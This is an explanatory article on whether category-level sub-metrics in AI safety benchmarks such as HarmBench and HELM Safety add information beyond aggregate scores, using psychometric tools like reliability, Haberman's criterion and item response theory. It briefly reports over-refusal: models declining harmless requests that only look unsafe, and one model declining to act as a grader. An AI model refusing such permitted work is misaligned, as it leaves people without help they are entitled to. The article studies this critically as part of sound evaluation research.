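# Whether detailed sub-metrics add information beyond aggregate safety scores for AI models

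## What do an aggregate safety score and its sub-metrics measure?

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model produces harmful, biased or otherwise unwanted output under set conditions. Most evaluations test large language models, which generate text in reply to a written prompt. Developers publish results when they release a model, and academic groups publish rankings of many models. Both usually lead with an aggregate score, which averages a model's results over many prompts, categories or benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts with a rule for scoring the responses). Sub-metrics are any finer measures, such as the pass rate on prompts about weapons, a graded rating of how harmful a response is, or a test for a single behaviour like flattery. What a sub-metric can add to the aggregate depends on how evaluators calculate both.

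### From a prompt to a score

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, shows the basic steps of safety testing. It contains 510 behaviours that most people would not want a public model to exhibit, such as writing a program that secretly records what someone types. Each behaviour becomes a test prompt, and the prompt together with its scoring rule is called an item. The tested model responds to the prompt, and a judge marks the response as harmful or not. The judge may be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model. A refusal, where the model declines the request, counts as a pass on a harmful prompt. The pass rate is the share of prompts that the model passes.

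Researchers who deliberately attack models count from the other side and report an attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the test prompts aimed at a behaviour $y$, $f(x_i)$ is the model's response, and $c$ equals 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in the response and 0 if not. If 10 of 100 prompts succeed, the attack success rate is 10% and the pass rate is 90%.

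The meaning of an attack success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that some studies allow one try per prompt, while others allow many and count the best. If each try has a 10% chance of success on every prompt, the attack success rate is 10% with one try and $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, with ten independent tries, counting any success. If attacks always succeed on the same ten prompts out of 100 and never on the rest, the rate is 10% either way.

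The judge is also only a stand-in for an ideal expert, whose verdict is the one people care about. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between the two verdicts. For most HarmBench items, the judge is a language model that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the job. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, it is a program that checks whether the protected text appears in the response. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with the crude word-matching judges of earlier studies, changing the permitted response length alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30%.

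HarmBench sorts its items by content and by form. The seven content categories are cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, and general harm. The four forms are standard prompts, which make a bare request; contextual prompts, which attach background material to the request; copyright prompts; and prompts that use images. A category score, the most common kind of sub-metric, is the pass rate on the items in one content category.

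HELM Safety, a public ranking from Stanford University, adds another layer of averaging. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, combined five benchmarks:

- BBQ, multiple-choice questions that test for social bias
- SimpleSafetyTests, 100 short and blatantly unsafe requests
- HarmBench
- AnthropicRedTeam, taken from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers
- XSTest, 450 prompts that mix unsafe requests with harmless ones that only look unsafe

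BBQ's questions have correct answers, so it needs no judge. On the other four benchmarks, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each score every response, and HELM takes the mean of their scores. It then averages the five benchmark scores into one number between 0 and 1, where higher means less risk. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the project since June 1, 2026, and will add no new evaluations to the rankings.

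Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked highest on safety, was hard to use as a judge because it often declined to grade harmful text. In one trial, Kaiyom and colleagues got a usable verdict from it on only 73% of responses. Results also depend on how the grades are interpreted. The two judges use a five-point scale (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*). If one judge gives full marks and the other gives a point less, the response still earns most of the credit in HELM's average. Stewart and colleagues counted such a response as a failure because they wanted a pass-or-fail result.

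An average also weights its components, even if nobody chose the weights carefully. HELM gives each benchmark a fifth of the total. In HELM's later releases, SimpleSafetyTests has 100 items and AnthropicRedTeam has 995, so one failed prompt lowers the aggregate by 0.2 percentage points in SimpleSafetyTests and by about 0.02 in AnthropicRedTeam. HarmBench averages over items, so its larger categories count for more. Of the 398 HarmBench items that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 100 concern copyright and 25 concern harassment. Copyright therefore counts four times as much as harassment, which is hard to defend as a ranking of harms.

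### Over-refusal, rank correlation, saturation and reliability

XSTest is included because it tests for over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it looks harmful, as when a model will not explain how to "kill" a stuck computer program. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a rank correlation of 0.89, across 32 models from 2024 and earlier, between how often a model over-refused and how often it refused truly harmful prompts.

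A rank correlation measures how far two scores put the same models in the same order. The usual version, Spearman's, is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $m$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one test and 1, 2, 4, 3 on another, the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ is 0.8. So 0.89 is a close match: the models that refused the most harmful requests were mostly the ones that refused the most harmless ones. Some of what looked like safety was a general readiness to refuse.

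Rankings are meaningful only while a test still separates the models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. It found saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks covering knowledge, coding and other abilities. Safety tests can be saturated too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team* pages mark both of these HELM components as saturated.

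Reliability is the share of the variance in scores between models that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. The chapter lists four main sources of error in AI tests: the wording of the prompt, randomness in the model's output, disagreement between judges, and chance in which items the test includes.

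Sub-metrics tend to be less reliable than the aggregate because each rests on fewer prompts. Suppose that models' true pass rates lie around 90% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On 400 prompts, the sampling error of a 90% score is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/400}$, or 1.5 points, and reliability is $25/(25+2.25)$, about 0.92. On 25 prompts, the error is 6 points and reliability falls to $25/(25+36)$, about 0.41, so more than half of the variation between models' scores would be noise. Saturation lowers reliability further, since the true differences shrink toward zero while some error remains.

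### Two models with the same aggregate

Now suppose that a benchmark has four harm categories with 100 prompts each, and that two models get these pass rates:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 90% |

Each model fails 40 of 400 prompts, so both have an aggregate score of 90. The sub-metrics show that Model B responds harmfully to four in ten category 4 requests, compared with one in ten for Model A. The models may also need different fixes, because Model B's failures are concentrated in one category while Model A's are spread across all of them.

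Is the gap in category 4 real? For two scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ on $n$ prompts each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A(1-s_A)}{n} + \frac{s_B(1-s_B)}{n}}$$

With 0.9, 0.6 and 100 prompts this comes to 0.057. The gap of 0.30 is 5.2 standard errors wide, well past the conventional threshold of 1.96, so the luck of the draw is a poor explanation. (The perfect scores are less certain than they look. Zero failures in 100 prompts is still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%.)

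The answer changes for smaller categories. On 20 prompts, 18 passes against 12 is still a 30-point gap, but it is only 2.3 standard errors. That is enough for a comparison planned in advance. Picking the widest gap from four categories calls for a threshold of about 2.5, because checking more categories raises the chance of finding a large gap by luck. HarmBench's two smallest categories in HELM are close to this size, with 22 and 25 items.

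The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 100 prompts in category 4 are ten requests, each worded ten ways, and the model treats all ten wordings alike, there are only ten independent observations. The standard error grows to 0.18, and the gap shrinks to 1.7 standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues make a similarly cautious adjustment in their saturation measure, replacing $n$ with its square root, but they do so to keep very large benchmarks from looking too precise. As a general rule, this would overstate the uncertainty for prompts that are independent.

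A model's own randomness also affects its scores. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts. These changes partly cancel in an average over many prompts, but they are not spread evenly across categories. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and classed a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses got the same verdict. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. If category 4 is copyright, a second run could therefore change Model B's 60% much more than its perfect scores.

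More prompts and repeated runs reduce all of this noise, but they don't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Suppose Model B handles 90 of the category 4 prompts safely, but often with a long explanation that the judge mistakes for help. If the judge wrongly fails a third of those 90, Model B scores 60%, and repeated runs will give about the same score.

Even if the gap survives every check, it may have little to do with harm. Under HarmBench's rules, a response counts as harmful if the model clearly tried to carry out the request, even if the code it wrote does not work. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate willingness from skill, but it means that a model can fail the test without giving a criminal useful help. A search engine may already give the same help. One of the researchers spent ten minutes on Google for each of 20 sampled requests from two older collections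 and could satisfy about half of them. The figure for HarmBench's contextual prompts was zero. Copyright raises a different doubt because, as Stewart and colleagues argue, whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, and much less on whether it recognises a harmful request.

How often people make each kind of request also matters. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest multiplying the failure rate in each category by that category's share of real requests. If categories 1 to 3 each make up one request in 100 and category 4 makes up one in 10,000, Model A gives about 3,010 harmful responses per million requests and Model B gives 40. If category 4 instead makes up one request in 100 and the others one in 10,000 each, Model A gives 1,030 and Model B gives 4,000. With the same failure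 rates from the table, Model B is therefore about 75 times better or four times worse than Model A, depending on how common each category is, even without accounting for the severity of each harm.

### Three separate questions

Model B's 60% therefore raises three questions, and people often run them together.

*Does the sub-metric differ from the aggregate beyond noise?* The answer can be clear from a single table, as it is here, but answering it across many models takes data. If models that do well overall nearly always do well in category 4, a reader could estimate the category score from the aggregate and lose little information. The sub-metric would then have high redundancy, meaning that other available measures can largely reconstruct it. There are formal tests for redundancy.

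A sub-metric has incremental validity if adding it to the measures already in use improves the prediction of an outside outcome, such as the number of confirmed harmful responses per million conversations after release. A category score can be completely distinct from the aggregate and still have no incremental validity, for instance if its prompts look nothing like what users send. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that the further a claim goes beyond what a test measures, the stronger the evidence for it must be. A claim about the 100 prompts in category 4 needs little more than the results on those prompts, but a claim about real-world harm also needs data from outside the test.

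A sub-metric may predict better than the aggregate score and still do worse than a simple baseline, because the aggregate may itself be a poor predictor. A baseline is a prediction or score that needs no detailed evaluation. Suppose that the previous version of Model B gave harmful responses to 40% of category 4 requests in actual use. Using that figure as the forecast for the new version requires no new testing, and may be as accurate as a forecast based on running all 400 prompts. Another baseline is a program that refuses every request, which would score 100% in all four categories.

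## How can one test whether a sub-metric repeats the aggregate score?

To test whether a category score repeats the aggregate score, evaluators need both scores for many models. Model B passed 60% of the prompts in one category and 90% overall, but one model's results can't show whether the two scores are redundant across models in general.

### Correlation and its correction for noise

The simplest check is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the sub-metric and the aggregate score. It uses the scores' actual values, while a rank correlation uses only their order. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in one score that can be predicted from the other with a straight line, so a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 64%.

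Because a category is part of its own aggregate, the two will correlate even if the category has nothing in common with the rest of the benchmark. For example, four unrelated categories with the same spread each correlate at 0.5 with their average, and $k$ such categories each correlate at $1/\sqrt{k}$. The usual fix is to correlate the category with the average of the other categories.

Noise pushes the other way. Random error in either score lowers the correlation, so two categories that measure the same thing can look distinct merely because each has few prompts. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and traits, correct for this with the reliabilities of the two scores:

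$$\hat\rho_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}$$

Here $r_{12}$ is the observed correlation, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities. The result estimates the correlation between the true scores, which are the pass rates the models would have over unlimited similar prompts.

Suppose two categories correlate at 0.55. If both have a reliability of 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.61 and the categories are fairly distinct. If both have a reliability of 0.625, it is 0.88, and much of the apparent difference between them was noise. When reliabilities are low, the corrected figure can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.65 with reliabilities of 0.625 gives 1.04. Such a result is best read as no evidence that the categories differ.

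The correction works only if the errors in the two scores are independent. One judge usually scores every category, and if it wrongly marks one model's style as compliance, all of that model's scores fall together. This raises the correlation for a reason unrelated to safety, and the correction inflates it further. Adding a few old models that fail everything to a group of good ones will also make almost any two categories correlate strongly.

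Readers never see true scores. Even if the true correlation were known exactly, a reader who cares about one category would still have to choose between that category's noisy score and the steadier aggregate score.

### Haberman's criterion

Exam boards faced this problem before AI developers did, because they often report subscores, which are marks for parts of an exam, alongside the total mark. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines for deciding which subscores are worth reporting. His criterion compares how well the observed subscore and the observed total each estimate the true subscore. The same comparison works for a category score and an aggregate safety score.

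Without any test results, the best guess for every model is the average of the group. The mean squared error of that guess equals the variance of the true category scores. Any better guess removes part of this error, and Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, call that part the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE:

$$\mathrm{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the guess}}{\text{variance of the true category scores}}$$

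For a straight-line prediction, the PRMSE is the squared correlation between the true category score and whichever score the prediction uses. If that is the observed category score $s$, the squared correlation is simply the reliability $R_s$. This follows because the observed score is the true score $s_t$ plus an independent error, so the covariance of the two is $\mathrm{Var}(s_t)$ and the squared correlation is $\mathrm{Var}(s_t)/\mathrm{Var}(s)$. If the prediction uses the observed aggregate $x$, the squared correlation is

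$$\rho^2(s_t, x) = \rho^2(s_t, x_t)\, R_x$$

where $x_t$ is the true aggregate and $R_x$ its reliability. By Haberman's criterion, a category score has added value if and only if

$$R_s > \rho^2(s_t, x_t)\, R_x$$

The overlap between the category and the aggregate doesn't need to be removed here, because an aggregate that predicts the category well is still a good predictor, even if it does so partly because it contains the category.

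Sinharay and Haberman's module applies the criterion to an American exam for future primary school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects. One candidate scored 12 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, but had a nearly average total. The estimate of her true mathematics score is 13.1 based on her mathematics score and 18.3 based on her total. The criterion shows which kind of estimate has the smaller error across all candidates, but not which is right for her. In mathematics the subscore was more accurate, with a reliability of 0.85 against 0.76 for the total. In the other three subjects the total was more accurate, with 0.72 against 0.71 in reading, 0.74 against 0.67 in social studies and 0.79 against 0.72 in science.

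A combined mathematics and science score can predict performance in science better than a science score alone. Sinharay and colleagues showed this by dividing the questions into three short exams of matched difficulty, each with ten questions per subject. The science score on one exam correlated at 0.42 with the science score on another, and at 0.50 with that other exam's combined score.

Profiles were unstable too. On the first short exam, 384 candidates scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, and only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science on each of the other two. Another 373 scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science, and only about half of them did better in science the next time. (Mathematics was a little easier on average, which helps to explain why the two groups differ.)

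Evaluators can run the same check on an AI benchmark by randomly splitting each category's prompts into two halves. They then test whether a category's score on one half predicts its score on the other half better than the aggregate score does.

### How many prompts does a category need?

Suppose models have a mean pass rate of 0.80 in some category, and their true pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose also that the aggregate has a reliability of 0.95 and its true correlation with the category is 0.85. The aggregate's side of the criterion is then $0.85^2 \times 0.95$, or 0.686.

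The category's reliability depends on the number of prompts, $n$. If each prompt is an independent trial with the same chance of a pass for a given model, the errors are binomial, and a model with true pass rate $p$ has an error variance of $p(1-p)/n$. Averaged over models, this comes to $(0.80 \times 0.20 - 0.10^2)/n$, or $0.15/n$, so the reliability is

$$R_s = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.15/n}$$

| Prompts in the category | Category reliability | Aggregate's figure | Typical error using the category score | Typical error using the aggregate |
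|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.625 | 0.686 | 6.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 33 | 0.688 | 0.686 | 5.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 0.870 | 0.686 | 3.6 points | 5.6 points |

The typical error is the root mean squared error in percentage points, and guessing the average for every model would give an error of 10 points. With 25 prompts, the aggregate predicts a model's performance in the category better than the category score does. The two are equally accurate at about 33 prompts, and the category score is much more accurate at 100. If HarmBench's categories behaved like this one, its 25 harassment items would be too few for the category score to improve on the aggregate, but its 100 copyright items would be more than enough.

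The break-even point is sensitive to how much the models differ. If their true pass rates had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the aggregate's figure stayed the same, the category would need about 138 prompts. This matters most on benchmarks close to saturation.

Binomial error is a cautious assumption when every model gets the same prompts. The binomial formula counts the luck of drawing hard or easy prompts as error, but that luck moves all the models' scores together and hardly changes the comparison between them. If the chance of a pass varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, in the same way for every model, the error variance drops from $0.15/n$ to $0.11/n$ and the break-even point drops to about 24 prompts. The 25-prompt category that failed the criterion would then narrowly pass. Near-duplicate prompts raise the break-even point.

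The small number of models is a bigger worry. The calculation above takes the true correlation of 0.85 as known, but evaluators have to estimate it. With 30 models, the estimate's 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.71 to 0.93 even without measurement error. The aggregate's figure could then be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.82, and the break-even point anywhere from about 13 to 66 prompts. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to use standard statistical tests to decide whether a difference between the two sides of the criterion is more than chance. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) again names sampling variability as a gap in Haberman's original method. This gap is much more serious for AI benchmarks than for exams, which often have thousands of candidates.

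Failing the criterion also doesn't make a category score worthless. *Are the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 Suitable for Use in India?*, an analysis of two mental health questionnaires, points out that Haberman's procedure does not test what a subscore contributes once the total is taken into account. In the 25-prompt example, the category score alone has a PRMSE of 0.625 and the aggregate alone 0.686. If their errors are independent, the best combination of the two reaches 0.79. A reader who must choose one number should take the aggregate, but a reader who has both can do better than with either. (For outcomes outside the test, Haberman (2008), in *Subscores and Validity*, proved that the gain in explained variance from adding subscores cannot exceed the reliability of the part of them that the total fails to predict.)

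### How often do exam subscores pass?

Exam subscores usually fail this kind of test. In *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, Sinharay (2010) combined a survey of real exams with simulations and concluded that subscores have to meet strict standards of reliability and distinctness. Sinharay and colleagues report that 16 of the 25 exams surveyed had no subscore that passed Haberman's criterion, although several of them published subscores anyway. In the other nine, only some subscores passed. The simulations suggested that a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a corrected correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85. Subscores of ten questions added nothing even at a corrected correlation of 0.7, according to a passage from the same research quoted in *The Use of Subscores in Higher Education* (Meijer, Boevé and colleagues, 2017).

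Even a sub-metric based on many questions may not add information beyond the aggregate score. Sinharay and colleagues describe a school reading test with 55 vocabulary questions and 18 comprehension questions. The vocabulary subscore had a respectable reliability of 0.85, but the total score predicted true vocabulary scores slightly better, with a PRMSE of 0.87.

*A Survey to Explore the Conditions under Which Subscores Have Added Value* (Sinharay and Feinberg, 2024) later covered 36 testing programmes. Edwards (2025), in *Book Review*, says fewer than one in four of the subscores were useful, and suggests that this is probably a direct result of exam writers' success in building tests that measure one thing.

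Edwards's explanation is a reason to doubt that the same failure rate applies to AI safety. Exam writers often drop questions that don't fit the rest, while safety researchers collect prompts about weapons, copyright and harassment because people worry about all of them. Nobody designed those prompts to measure a single trait, and developers may train models more heavily against some harms than others. Safety categories could therefore be more distinct than exam subjects.

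They may also need more items. Reliability grows with test length along the Spearman–Brown curve:

$$R_n = \frac{n R_1}{1 + (n-1)R_1}$$

where $R_1$ is the reliability of a single item. Haberman, Sinharay and colleagues, in *Subscores*, draw the curve for an $R_1$ of 0.15, at which a test reaches a reliability of 0.80 with about 23 questions. In the worked example above, a single prompt has a reliability of only 0.0625, so the same 0.80 takes 60 prompts. The exam rule of about 20 questions is probably too lenient for a safety category that most models mostly pass.

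### Reconstructing a measure from its peers

Haberman's criterion compares a category score with a single aggregate score. A reader who already has six category scores may want to know whether a seventh adds information beyond those six. The natural test is to predict the seventh from the other six and measure how much of its variation the prediction leaves unexplained.

Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, did this for 12 benchmarks of spatial reasoning and related skills that matter for robots. They had scores for 51 models, though not every model had a score on every benchmark. For each benchmark they fitted a ridge regression on the other 11. This is a regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero, which makes it less likely to chase noise when there are few models. They left out one model at a time, fitted the regression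 to the rest and predicted the missing model's score. The result is a cross-validated $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(s_i - \hat s_{(-i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(s_i - \bar s\right)^2}$$

where $s_i$ is model $i$'s score on the target benchmark, $\hat s_{(-i)}$ is the prediction from a regression that never used model $i$, and $\bar s$ is the average score. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction. A value of 0 means that the other benchmarks predict no better than the average, and negative values are possible.

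Where2Place, a test of pointing to free space in an image, had the highest value at 0.73, and RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, had the lowest at 0.32. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged two pairs of near-duplicate benchmarks before averaging, 22 of the 51 models moved three or more places in the ranking. Before the merge, models had gained or lost places because the average counted some skills twice.

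A high $R^2$ is good evidence of redundancy. A low one is harder to interpret because noise can't be predicted, as Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge. The highest possible $R^2$ is roughly the target's reliability, which is the share of its variance that isn't noise. If a category has a reliability of 0.625 and an $R^2$ of 0.50, its peers explain 80% of its non-noise variance. With a reliability of 0.95, the same $R^2$ would leave nearly half of that variance unexplained.

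By the binomial formula, sampling error accounts for only about 3.5% of the variance between models on RealWorldQA, which has 765 questions, an average score of 68% and a standard deviation of 9 points. Where2Place was the easiest to reconstruct even though it has only 100 questions. RealWorldQA may be distinct, but many of the scores in the data were reported by developers, who can differ in how they run the test, and the regression used just 42 models.

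Leaving out one model at a time can also make reconstruction look too easy, because several models in the audit are modified versions of a shared base model. When one of them is left out, the regression is still fitted to a closely related model that is likely to have similar scores. Leaving out whole model families would be a harder and fairer test.

### Factor analysis

Unlike peer reconstruction, which examines one measure at a time, factor analysis uses the whole table of correlations to estimate how many underlying dimensions, or latent factors, could have produced it.

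A common first step is to compute the eigenvalues of the sub-metrics' correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variance along one direction, in units where a single measure contributes 1, so the eigenvalues of six measures add up to 6. If all six measures correlate at $r$ with each other, the largest eigenvalue is $1 + 5r$ and each of the others is $1 - r$. The largest is therefore 1 if the measures are uncorrelated and 6 if they are identical. Sinharay and colleagues describe a basic skills exam with six published subscores, where the largest eigenvalue was 4.3 and the rest were below 0.5. One direction held 72% of the variance, which made it hard to claim that the exam measured six distinct skills. For another exam, an expert committee had identified seven areas of computer literacy, but factor analysis found only one factor, so the exam reports one overall score.

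An old rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, but chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even in pure noise, especially when there are few models. Parallel analysis corrects for this by computing eigenvalues for many random tables with the same number of models and measures as the real one. The analyst keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds what the random tables usually produce at the same rank. With 30 models and seven unrelated categories, the largest random eigenvalue is typically around 1.8, so an analyst using this method would reject a first factor with an eigenvalue of 1.6, even though the old rule would keep it.

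Factor analysis is poor at finding a single odd category because a factor is something that several measures share. Suppose that five categories correlate at 0.7 with each other and a sixth correlates with none of them. The eigenvalues are 3.8, 1.0 and four of 0.3. Random tables usually have a second eigenvalue above 1, so parallel analysis would keep one factor and miss the sixth category, even though it's the only one that the others cannot predict. Peer reconstruction would find it, provided that its scores were reliable.

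The method also doesn't show what a factor measures. In Navasardyan and Davtyan's audit of spatial benchmarks, the first principal component explained 55% of the variance. It had a rank correlation of 0.95 with a general capability score from nine other benchmarks, so it may not have measured a distinct spatial ability. After they removed that general score from each spatial benchmark, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.49 to 0.25, which means about half of what the benchmarks shared was general ability. A dominant factor in safety scores would need the same check before researchers could interpret it as a measure of safety.

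Factors also don't have to follow the official categories. *IRT scoring procedures for TIMSS data* analyzes an international school mathematics test and reports correlations above 0.95 between countries' scores in the official content areas. Subscores built from the patterns in the answers correlated at only about 0.15 to 0.6. The test contained several dimensions, but its published categories didn't match them well. A benchmark with redundant harm categories could also contain a useful distinction that cuts across them, such as between direct requests and requests disguised as fiction.

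Finding two factors doesn't guarantee that separate scores for them are useful. *Polish translation and validation of the student satisfaction and self-confidence in learning scale* describes a questionnaire that 827 healthcare students filled in. A model with separate factors for satisfaction and self-confidence fitted the answers better than a model with one factor. Yet the total score predicted each trait more accurately than that trait's own score did, with a PRMSE of 0.80 against a reliability of 0.71 for satisfaction, and 0.90 against 0.71 for self-confidence. With enough data, a statistical test can detect a difference between two traits that is too small for their noisy separate scores to measure usefully.

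### Item response theory

Category scores discard the results on individual prompts. Item response theory keeps them, and models the chance that a particular test-taker passes a particular item. In its two-parameter logistic form, the chance that an AI model passes prompt $j$ is

$$P(y_j = 1 \mid \eta) = \frac{\exp(\alpha_j + \beta_j \eta)}{1 + \exp(\alpha_j + \beta_j \eta)}$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The latent trait $\eta$ (which for a safety test would be something like general safety) has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models. The intercept $\alpha_j$ is higher for easier prompts. The slope $\beta_j$ controls how sharply the prompt separates models that are high on the trait from those that are low.

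Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares (2024), in *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective*, use an example with three items, whose intercepts are 1, 0 and −2 and whose slopes are 1, 1.5 and 2. An average test-taker has a 73% chance of passing the first item, 50% the second and 12% the third. For a test-taker one standard deviation above average, the chances are 88%, 82% and 50%. The third item is the hardest and shows the largest increase.

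The formula assumes local independence, which means that once $\eta$ is known, a model's result on one prompt does not help predict its result on another. This assumption makes redundancy testable. If two models have the same general safety, but one keeps failing weapons prompts and the other keeps failing harassment prompts, a single number cannot explain how their failures cluster. The analyst can then add a second trait, so that the exponent becomes $\alpha_j + \beta_{j1}\eta_1 + \beta_{j2}\eta_2$, or give each harm category its own trait and let the traits correlate.

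A version with more traits will always fit the data at least as well, since it has more parameters to adjust. A fair comparison therefore uses results that the fitting never saw. The analyst hides some of the results, fits both versions to the rest, and has each version predict the chance of a pass for every hidden one. The usual measure of error is the log-loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big]$$

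where $N$ is the number of hidden results, $p_i$ is the predicted chance of a pass and $y_i$ is the actual result. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.69. Confident mistakes are expensive. A failure costs 2.3 if the predicted chance of a pass was 90%, but only 0.9 if it was 60%.

Model B from the first section, for example, passes 60% of category 4 and everything in the other categories. If category 4 is no harder than the others for most models, a version with one trait will predict a pass rate of about 90% for Model B in every category. Its log-loss on the hidden category 4 results will be about 0.98, which is worse than predicting 50% for every result. A version with a separate trait for category 4 might predict 60% there and 99% elsewhere, which would reduce the log-loss on that category to 0.67. Averaged over four categories of equal size, the log-loss is 0.33 with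 one trait and 0.18 with two. If most models resembled Model A, with the same pass rate in every category, the second trait would barely improve the predictions and might make them slightly worse by fitting noise.

The method needs a lot of data. A benchmark with 400 prompts has 400 intercepts and 400 slopes to estimate, and with 30 models, each pair is estimated from 30 results. If 29 of the 30 models pass a prompt, evaluators can learn almost nothing about its slope, and saturated benchmarks have many such prompts. Navasardyan and Davtyan mention an earlier project, Metabench, that fitted item response theory to 28,632 items from six language model benchmarks, but it had results from more than 5,000 models. Safety evaluators rarely have results from nearly that many. They can use prior assumptions about the parameters or fix all the slopes to be equal, but either choice affects how easily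 they can detect a second trait.

A second trait that improves the predictions may be an artifact of the prompts or the judge. Near-duplicate prompts violate local independence and may appear in the fit as a separate dimension. A group of prompts on which the judge makes the same mistake with certain models may have the same effect. Removing near-duplicates and re-scoring with a different judge would help rule out these explanations.

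The choice of which results to hide matters as much as the score. If the analyst hides single results at random, both versions can still use most of a model's answers in category 4, and comparing their predictions shows whether the category has a pattern of its own. A stricter test hides all of a model's results in that category and predicts them from its other answers. If those predictions are consistently accurate across models, evaluators could have skipped the category and lost little information. In this test, a separate trait for category 4 can help only to the extent that it correlates with the other traits, and neither version would predict Model B's 60%.

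## How can one test whether a sub-metric improves a prediction?

A category score that no other score can reconstruct may still have no incremental validity, meaning that it doesn't improve the prediction of an outside outcome such as harmful responses after release. (Nobody can reconstruct a column of random numbers either.)

The concept of incremental validity comes from psychological testing. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) traces it to a 1963 article by Sechrest, who thought a test meant for clinics, schools or employers should do more than beat chance. He wanted tests to improve on easily obtained information, such as a brief case history or a short interview, and ideally on cheaper tests too. In a 1973 textbook, Wiggins added a comparison with the base rate, which is how common the outcome is.

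Base rates matter most when the outcome is rare. Suppose 5% of models have a serious flaw, and a test catches 80% of the flawed models but also flags 10% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 models, the test misses 10 flawed ones and wrongly flags 95 sound ones, making 105 errors. Declaring every model sound would make 50 errors, although the test may still be worth running if a missed flaw does much more harm than a false alarm. Schonemann and Heene (2009), in *Predictive validities*, prefer counting errors like this to reporting correlations. By their count, the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school, often led to more wrong decisions than admitting students at random would have.

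### Adding a category score to the aggregate

The usual test has four steps:

1. Choose an outcome and collect it for many models, along with their aggregate and category scores.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the aggregate alone, and note the explained variance, $R^2$.
3. Add the category score to the regression and note how much $R^2$ rises.
4. Compare the errors of both regressions on models that neither of them has used.

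With two predictors, the explained variance depends on only three correlations:

$$R^2 = \frac{r_{ya}^2 + r_{yc}^2 - 2\,r_{ya}\,r_{yc}\,r_{ac}}{1 - r_{ac}^2}$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $a$ is the aggregate score and $c$ is the category score. Suppose the outcome measures how safely models behave in actual use, which keeps the signs positive, and has a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose also that it has a correlation of 0.50 with the aggregate and 0.45 with the category score.

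| Correlation between aggregate and category | $R^2$, aggregate alone | $R^2$, both scores | Typical error, aggregate alone | Typical error, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.250 | 0.252 | 8.66 points | 8.65 points |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.303 | 8.66 points | 8.35 points |

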